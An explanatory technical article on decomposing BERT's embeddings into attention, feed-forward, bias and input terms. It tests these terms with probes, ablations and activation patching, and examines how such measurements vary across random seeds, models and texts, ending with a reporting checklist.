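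The offset seems specific to the feed-forward term. With the attention term alone, BERT's own output layer has an accuracy of 39.64%. Adding only the bias term lowers this to 35.69%, and adding only the feed-forward term lowers it to 22.20%. Mickus and colleagues also observe that this layer depends heavily on having the feed-forward and bias terms together.

One could test this explanation by replacing the bias term with its average over many positions instead of deleting it. If the term is mostly an offset, this should restore most of the lost accuracy.

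The new layer gets 9.72% from the bias term alone. The only parts of that term that vary with the text are the means and standard deviations from the normalizations, so these must carry some information about the missing word. Mickus and colleagues take this as a sign that the magnitude of BERT's vectors isn't entirely meaningless.

How much a term seems to matter also depends on which other terms are present. Removing the input term from the full embedding lowers the accuracy of BERT's own output layer by only 0.16 points. If the bias term is already missing, removing the input term lowers accuracy by about 10 points, from 32.45% to 22.20%.

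### Word senses and names

For the word-sense task, Mickus and colleagues used SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked the meaning of each word. They dropped words with only one sense and added up the vectors of words that BERT splits into pieces. They tried two methods:

- a nearest-neighbour method, which looks at the five most similar vectors of the same word, measured by cosine, and picks their most common sense
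- a small neural network with one layer shared by all words and a second layer for each word, which they trained five times per combination

Always choosing a word's most frequent sense gives an accuracy of 57%, and choosing at random gives 24%.

For name recognition, they used WNUT 2016, a dataset of informal, user-written text. They trained linear classifiers on vectors from the original BERT and from the version fine-tuned on CoNLL 2003 to recognize names. The score is the macro-averaged F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels the classifier finds, and weights rare types of name as heavily as common ones.

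| Terms used | Senses, neighbours | Senses, network | Names, original BERT | Names, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 54.36 | 58.09 ± 0.25 | 13.25 ± 4.37 | 12.83 ± 4.22 |
| Attention | 64.07 | 66.68 ± 0.24 | 32.91 ± 1.55 | 39.28 ± 0.66 |
| Feed-forward | 62.45 | 64.62 ± 0.14 | 30.76 ± 0.93 | 38.68 ± 0.95 |
| Bias | 55.40 | 57.32 ± 0.08 | 5.07 ± 0.20 | 9.98 ± 2.91 |
| Attention and bias | 64.40 | 66.72 ± 0.17 | 33.40 ± 0.79 | 38.77 ± 0.86 |
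| All except attention | 62.18 | 64.47 ± 0.16 | 31.76 ± 0.86 | 38.41 ± 1.34 |
| All except feed-forward | 64.44 | 66.69 ± 0.12 | 33.25 ± 0.76 | 39.06 ± 0.70 |
| All four | 63.94 | 65.95 ± 0.10 | 32.30 ± 1.14 | 38.52 ± 0.62 |

On word senses, the attention term alone beats the full embedding with both methods. With the network, the attention term's worst run (66.39%) is better than the best run with all four terms (66.08%). The feed-forward term has the largest share of the embedding, but leaving it out improves the result.

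The attention term is probably better than the full embedding for this task, but not by much. Their accuracies differ by 0.73 points. The training set of 142,642 words was 80% of the data, so the test set had about 17,800 words. The choice of test words alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.35 points. Since classifiers trained on different combinations mostly made the same predictions, the uncertainty about the difference should be smaller than that.

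The results for names are much less certain. In the original BERT, the attention term alone scores slightly higher than the full embedding and slightly lower than two combinations that include it, but all these differences are smaller than the spread between runs. Some averages depend on a single bad run. With all terms except the input, four runs scored between 31.72 and 33.99 and the fifth scored 13.63, which lowers the average from about 33.1 to 29.2. Mickus and colleagues attribute the high variance to the smaller training set of 46,469 examples.

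They suggest that the feed-forward term might be superfluous for recognizing names. The results are compatible with this, since leaving the term out doesn't lower the average in either model. But the feed-forward term alone comes within about two points of the attention term in the original BERT and within one point in the fine-tuned version, so it does carry information about names, though the other terms largely duplicate it.

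Fine-tuning improved the feed-forward term's score by 7.9 points, more than any other single term's score. This is a little surprising because the ranking of tokens by share changed the most for the attention term. We therefore can't use the change in a term's share to measure how much more useful the term has become.

### What each kind of test can show

The newly trained classifiers are probes, so they show what information one can recover from a term, not whether BERT uses that information. No module in BERT receives the final attention term separately, because the output layer gets only the sum of all four terms. Adding the feed-forward term can obscure word-sense information that a classifier could read from the attention term alone. The output layer can't undo the addition, so a term can be more useful to an outside classifier than to BERT.

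Deleting a term before BERT's own output layer tests more directly whether the model uses that term, because this layer is part of the model. But the deletion produces vectors that the layer was not trained on. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar input, and the results for the bias term suggest that the effect of unfamiliar input can be large.

Neither test removes a term's effect on later layers. If a feed-forward module added a vector for riverbanks because attention brought in "river", deleting the attention term from the finished embedding leaves that vector in place. Removing that vector too requires switching attention off while BERT is running.

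Deleting the attention term lowers masked-word accuracy by 8 points, to 49.41%, when BERT's own output layer makes the predictions. Preventing the attention modules from running would lower it by over 40 points, because BERT would have no information about the other words when it fills in a mask. By the calculation for the input term, its accuracy could then be at most around 15%, apart from what it might guess from the position.

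Intervening during the forward pass is the best test of whether the model needs a module, but the result depends on what replaces the module's output. Setting the output to zero also removes any constant offset that later modules depend on. Replacing the output with its average over many texts keeps the offset and removes only what is specific to the current text. Activation patching replaces the output with the module's output on a different, carefully chosen text and measures how the prediction changes.

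One can also remove a single property instead of a whole output. Amnesic probing, a method by Elazar and colleagues, removes a linguistic property such as part of speech from a model's vectors and checks whether the model's predictions change (described in Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*).

Interventions can also understate what a module normally does, because later modules may compensate for its absence. But they can show that a module is important even when its output is small. For example, skipping layers in Llama showed that layers with relatively short output vectors can matter about as much as layers with longer ones.

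### Does size predict the effect of switching a component off?

Two papers from 2026 compared component scores with the effects of interventions. They studied decoders, so their results don't directly validate the shares in BERT's embeddings.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* ranks all attention heads and feed-forward hidden units by how much they contribute to a particular word's score. It estimates these contributions by passing the word's output vector backwards through the network. The paper tested this ranking and several others by setting components to zero. In the recovery test, only the top-ranked components stay on, and the recovery score summarizes how much of the correct word's original probability they preserve as more of them are included. The recovery score can exceed 100 because removing components that lower the correct word's probability can raise it above its original value.

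The table gives the recovery scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. In the first, the model completes factual statements. In the second, it reads a sentence that introduces two people and then repeats one of the names, and it has to supply the other name.

| Ranking | Facts | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.55 | 27.54 |
| Length of each component's output | 67.25 | 65.02 |
| Attention heads by size of activation | 93.43 | 93.07 |
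| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 123.50 | 86.87 |

Ranking by length is usually much better than chance, so size contains some information about importance. But on the name task in Qwen3-4B, ranking by length scored 28.68, barely better than the 27.55 of a random ranking. Length also did worse than the method that takes into account which word the model is predicting. This makes sense, because a long vector can leave that word's score unchanged.

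Setting components to zero can create the unfamiliar inputs described above, so the paper also compared its scores with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the name task. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods mostly agreed on the most important heads, with 14 of the top 20 appearing in both rankings. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

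Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, instead measured a component's size by how strongly its output affects the numbers inside later modules. For a later feed-forward module, this is the length of the component's vector after multiplication by the module's first weight matrix. For a later attention head, it is how much the component's vector makes the attention scores vary between positions, because adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the softmax. A long vector counts as small if later modules are insensitive to its direction.

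They then subtracted a component's vector from the input of all later attention modules, or of all later feed-forward modules, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer between a component's score and the drop in prediction quality was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention modules and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward modules.

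These correlations are high, but they may be somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer and chose them to cover the whole range of scores. Components with very different scores are easier to rank than components with similar scores.

A large contribution doesn't guarantee that a component matters for a particular task. On the name task in GPT-2, Chen and colleagues compared sentences that repeat a name with controls that use three different names. In the controls, components that earlier patching experiments had identified as important appeared much less often among the main inputs to the heads they normally feed. In layers 2 to 6, their frequency fell by 30 to 70 percentage points, compared with at most 19 for other strong components. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit in both cases and hardly changed, so Chen and colleagues suggest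 that they act like a bias.

If a BERT module's share is large but stays the same whether or not a text requires some ability, such as matching a verb to its subject, the share probably doesn't reflect that ability. The module may still be necessary as an offset, as the bias term seems to be for BERT's output layer.

Chen and colleagues point out that models with BERT's order of normalization would need a different decomposition, and they didn't test any such models. For BERT, one could replace the output of each of the 24 modules with its average during the forward pass, measure how much masked-word accuracy drops, and compare this drop with the module's share. A high rank correlation between the two would be much better evidence that the share measures importance than any of the classifier experiments.

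### Finding the word that determines a verb

Arras and colleagues included BERT in their comparison, but they explained a prediction instead of an embedding. They asked which input words led a model to predict the singular or plural form of a verb. A grammar parser identified each verb's subject in their dataset of about 29,000 natural sentences, and they treated that subject as the correct answer.

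They compared three decomposition methods with two gradient-based ones. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the difference between the scores of the two verb forms and, layer by layer, divides it among the inputs in proportion to what each supplied. Like the exact sum for BERT, it treats attention weights and standard deviations as fixed. Its rule for GELU is equivalent to using the line through the origin. AttnLRP also gives credit to the tokens that determined the attention weights. ALTI-Logit extends the distance-based method ALTI to the score of a predicted word, but does not trace the feed-forward outputs back to input words.

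The table shows how often a part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
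| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

No method is best for every model, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why. AttnLRP does better than LRP in both BERT models, which suggests that LRP misses part of a word's influence by treating the attention weights as fixed, but LRP does better in GPT-2. Decomposition also has no clear advantage in BERT-base, where the length of the gradient does as well as AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues report no ALTI-Logit results for BERT because the method would need a substantial redesign for Post-LN models.

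Arras and colleagues checked the signs of the scores, expecting a positive score for the subject and zero or negative scores for all other tokens. In BERT-base, every method did worse on this test than random scores. They conclude that the expectation was wrong, since words other than the subject can also support the correct verb form.

The rest of the comparison has the same problem, because a model may rely on another word that happens to agree with the verb, and a method that correctly identifies this word would lose points. An earlier benchmark also mislabeled some subjects, because it used the first subject in each sentence even if it belonged to a different verb. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small for how highly it ranks the subject from about 0.60 to 0.81.

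## Whether the numbers hold for another seed, model or text

The four shares that Mickus and colleagues published describe one set of BERT weights, its two fine-tuned versions and one collection of texts. Training with a different random seed would have produced different weights, because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Experiments on translation models suggest that the sizes of the terms can also change with the seed. In BERT itself, the average context-mixing ratio hardly changes from seed to seed, but some more detailed results do change.

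### Six translation models

Mickus and Vázquez trained six models to translate into English. They trained three on the same 5 million Russian sentences, changing only the seed. They trained the other three on larger collections that also include Russian: 33 million sentences in Slavic languages, 58 million in Indo-European languages and 76 million in a much wider range of languages. Each model has six encoder and six decoder layers and trained for 72 hours, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps.

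Mickus and Vázquez decomposed the decoder's output embeddings in two ways. The sublayer-wise decomposition has terms for the input, attention to the source sentence, attention to the translation so far, the feed-forward outputs and the biases. The token-wise decomposition has terms for the source sentence, the translation so far and the biases, and uses the tangent method to split the feed-forward outputs. At each checkpoint, they averaged each term's norm ratio and cosine over 19,425 Russian test sentences with English translations.

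The first check compared two ways of running the decoder. In forced decoding, the decoder receives the reference translation and predicts its next word at each step. In beam search, it writes its own translation and keeps several candidates at each step. The averages from the two methods rose and fell almost in step during training, with a rank correlation above 0.986 for every model, term and measure.

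A high correlation across checkpoints shows only that the two methods' curves have a similar shape. It would be just as high if one method always gave a norm ratio 20% larger than the other. Averaging over thousands of sentences can also hide differences between the methods on individual sentences.

### Do the terms follow translation quality?

For each model, Mickus and Vázquez sampled pairs of checkpoints and compared the change in a term's average norm ratio or cosine with the change in BLEU score. The rank correlations were mostly high, so the sizes and directions of the terms do change as a model improves. But the correlations depended on the seed. For the cosine of the bias term, the correlation was 0.095 in one Russian model and 0.413 in another. These figures omit the sign of the correlation, so the difference between seeds may be even larger. A cosine that rises with BLEU in one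 model and falls in another could have the same reported correlation in both.

The correlations were often much lower for single sentences. Mickus and Vázquez took 3,000 sentences, compared two random checkpoints on each, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure better suited to single sentences. They note that many of the correlations may be spurious, judging by their p-values. A term's average size can therefore help describe a model, but its size in one sentence is a poor guide to how well the model translated that sentence.

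The results for attention to the translation so far also differed between the two decompositions. In the Indo-European model, the correlation between that attention term's cosine and BLEU was surprisingly low in the sublayer-wise version but the second-highest in the token-wise version. In one of the Russian models, it was the second-highest in the sublayer-wise version and the lowest in the token-wise version.

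These results are compatible because the attention term also includes material from the source sentence that earlier layers had already mixed in, while the token-wise term includes only what comes from the words of the translation. A result for one decomposition therefore doesn't necessarily hold for the other.

### Same data, different seed

If the training data determined the sizes of the terms, the three Russian models should resemble each other more than they resemble the other models. To test this, Mickus and Vázquez compared the curves of each norm ratio and cosine over all of training. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches two curves in time until they match as closely as possible and then measures the remaining distance, so a model doesn't count as different just because it learns faster.

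Two of the Russian models were often very far apart. In a permutation test, the Russian models were significantly closer to each other than other pairs were in only 8 of the 16 combinations of term and measure. None of the six token-wise combinations was significant (p-values from 0.222 to 0.503). Mickus and Vázquez conclude that a Transformer's geometry is often highly specific to the individual model, and that observations about one model may not hold for others.

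The sublayer-wise results are better than this conclusion suggests. No token-wise combination passed, so all the successes came from the ten sublayer-wise combinations, which would mean about eight of those ten passed. BERT's four shares also come from a sublayer-wise decomposition.

However, six models are too few to settle the matter. They form 15 pairs, only three of which consist of two Russian models. There are only 20 ways to choose three models out of six, so a test that reassigns the label "Russian" among whole models can never give a p-value below 0.05. The p-value for the norm ratio of source attention was 0.002, so the test must have shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, which they aren't, because one unusual model affects all five of its pairs. The significant results are therefore less certain than they appear, and the non-significant ones may only reflect the small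 number of models.

The comparison with other training data is also a fairly mild test, because all six models learned to translate Russian into English, and one of the Russian models has the same seed as the three models trained on more languages.

The main limitation for BERT is that Mickus and Vázquez rescaled the distances between models, so the results show which pairs are relatively far apart but not by how much. Two models with norm ratios of 0.50 and 0.51 would look very different if all the others were closer together. We therefore can't tell from these distances whether another seed would change a term by 2% or 50%.

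### Twenty-five copies of BERT

The translation models also differ from BERT in that they are decoders, are half as deep, and must combine two texts for their task. None had met its stopping criterion when the 72 hours ran out. Their results are a reason not to assume stability across seeds, but measuring how much BERT varies requires BERT models trained with different seeds.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT-base models so that researchers could test whether a result holds across training runs. The models differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. The paper distinguishes an artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure that produced it. A measurement of the original BERT describes an artifact, so a claim about the procedure requires several training runs.

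Kobayashi and colleagues measured the context-mixing ratio in all 25 copies, and in the released BERT-base on four datasets: Wikipedia articles, sentence pairs from ten genres (MNLI), film reviews (SST-2) and news (CoNLL 2003). The table gives the mean ratios in percent, with the average number of tokens per text in each dataset in brackets. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation over the 25 copies, using the Wikipedia texts.

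| What the ratio includes | Wikipedia (122) | MNLI (39) | SST-2 (25) | CoNLL (21) | 25 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 91.7 | 96.1 ± 0.1 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 80.3 | 79.0 | 85.2 ± 0.4 |
| Lengths and residual | 22.3 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 22.4 | 21.9 ± 0.3 |
| Lengths, residual and normalization | 18.8 | 18.3 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 17.5 ± 0.4 |

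The values in the last two rows are almost the same for every text, although the texts differ greatly in subject and length. The values in the first two rows fall as the texts get shorter.

The seed makes little difference. With normalization included, the standard deviation across seeds is 0.4 percentage points, about 2% of the mean. The differences between model sizes are far larger.

The released BERT, however, is 1.3 points above the average of the copies, or about three standard deviations, so it doesn't look like another run of the same training procedure. Sellam and colleagues trained the copies on full-length sequences of 512 tokens throughout, whereas the original training used 128 tokens for the first 90% of the steps. They also trained for two million steps, and used a more recent collection of text because the original dataset isn't available. They couldn't reproduce the original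 BERT exactly with either one or two million steps. Any of these training differences could explain the gap. Most of the gap appears only when the ratio includes normalization, so the learned gains are the most likely source.

### Details that vary more than the average

The value and output matrices multiply a vector's length by 0.88 on average in both the released BERT and the 25 copies, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 over the copies. The factor varies much more between layers. Its largest value for any single layer is 1.05 in the released BERT and 1.43 among the copies, so at least one copy has a layer that lengthens vectors considerably.

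The relationship with word frequency also depends on the seed. In the released BERT, the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its mixing ratio is −0.54. Kobayashi and colleagues found an average of −0.36 over the 25 copies, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Common words therefore probably tend to take relatively more from their context in nearly all copies, but we can't tell from one model how strong this tendency is. Without normalization, the correlation varies much less between copies, with an average of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.02.

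This correlation also depends on which tokens are included. It is between −0.40 and −0.42 on the three datasets with shorter texts, noticeably weaker than on Wikipedia. Without the classification token and the separators, which make up a larger share of a short text, it is between −0.50 and −0.58 on all four datasets.

Sellam and colleagues found a similar contrast in the models' behavior. They trained small classifiers on the 25 copies to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was 62.6%, with a spread of only 1.2 points. But the correlation between the classifiers' gender bias for an occupation and the actual proportion of women in it ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the copy.

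### What this means for BERT's shares

The 25 copies are good evidence that, whatever the seed, a block in BERT-base takes much less from other tokens than it keeps. They are only indirect evidence about the shares, because the shares measure a different quantity.

If the shares varied as little as the mixing ratio does, by about 2%, a feed-forward share of 0.425 would vary by about 0.01. The attention share is at least 0.125 lower, so the feed-forward share would still be larger in most copies even if the shares varied five times as much. The feed-forward term's lead in the final embedding is therefore probably due to BERT's training procedure rather than to chance in one run.

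The shares could vary more than that, because they are sensitive to extreme coordinates, which differ between copies of BERT-base. The bias term's lead at layer 11 seems especially uncertain for this reason. When Kobayashi and colleagues measured the feed-forward modules' effect on the mixing of tokens in 2023, they included three copies of BERT-base with other seeds and a second dataset. They describe the results as similar but don't give a spread in the main text.

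Computing the four shares for all 25 copies would settle most of this and requires only forward passes. Sellam and colleagues also released 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five copies, so one could repeat the comparison of training curves on BERT itself.

Such a study would have two sources of uncertainty, the seeds and the texts. The Multi-Bootstrap, a method by Sellam and colleagues, accounts for both. It draws 25 models at random from the 25 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and draws the test examples the same way. It then computes the average and repeats this, for example, 1,000 times. The spread of these averages estimates the uncertainty.

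Resampling only the seeds or only the examples can make a result look too certain. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias, the p-value was 0.005 with only the seeds resampled, 0.053 with only the examples resampled and 0.132 with both. For each component's share of an embedding, the resampled examples should be whole texts, because tokens from the same text aren't independent.

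### What to report

Two measurements of BERT are comparable only if both come with the following information:

- The model and checkpoint, including the repository and the number of training steps. The numerical precision belongs here too, since Mickus and Vázquez needed 64-bit numbers to pass their check that the terms add up.
- The text, with the number and length of the sequences. The Wikipedia sequences that Kobayashi and colleagues used, for example, each join two consecutive paragraphs and have at most 128 tokens.
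- The tokens included in the average, especially special tokens, punctuation and masked positions.
- Where the mean shifts and the biases go. This can change even within one research group: Kobayashi and colleagues left the value biases with the tokens in 2021, but Kobayashi and colleagues moved them to a separate bias term in 2023.
- The measure, and whether it includes the residual connection and normalization.
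- The method of averaging over tokens and layers, with the mean of the ratios kept apart from the ratio of the sums.
- The spread over seeds, or a statement that the figure comes from one model.

A full description of the 17.5% figure covers the models, the text and the calculation. The figure is the mean context-mixing ratio by vector length, including the residual connection and normalization, in 25 copies of BERT-base after two million training steps. The standard deviation over seeds is 0.4 points. The text was 992 Wikipedia sequences averaging 122 tokens. The calculation included all tokens, about 12% of which were masked. It subtracted each vector's own mean, left value biases with the tokens, excluded the normalization bias, and averaged the ratios over tokens and layers.
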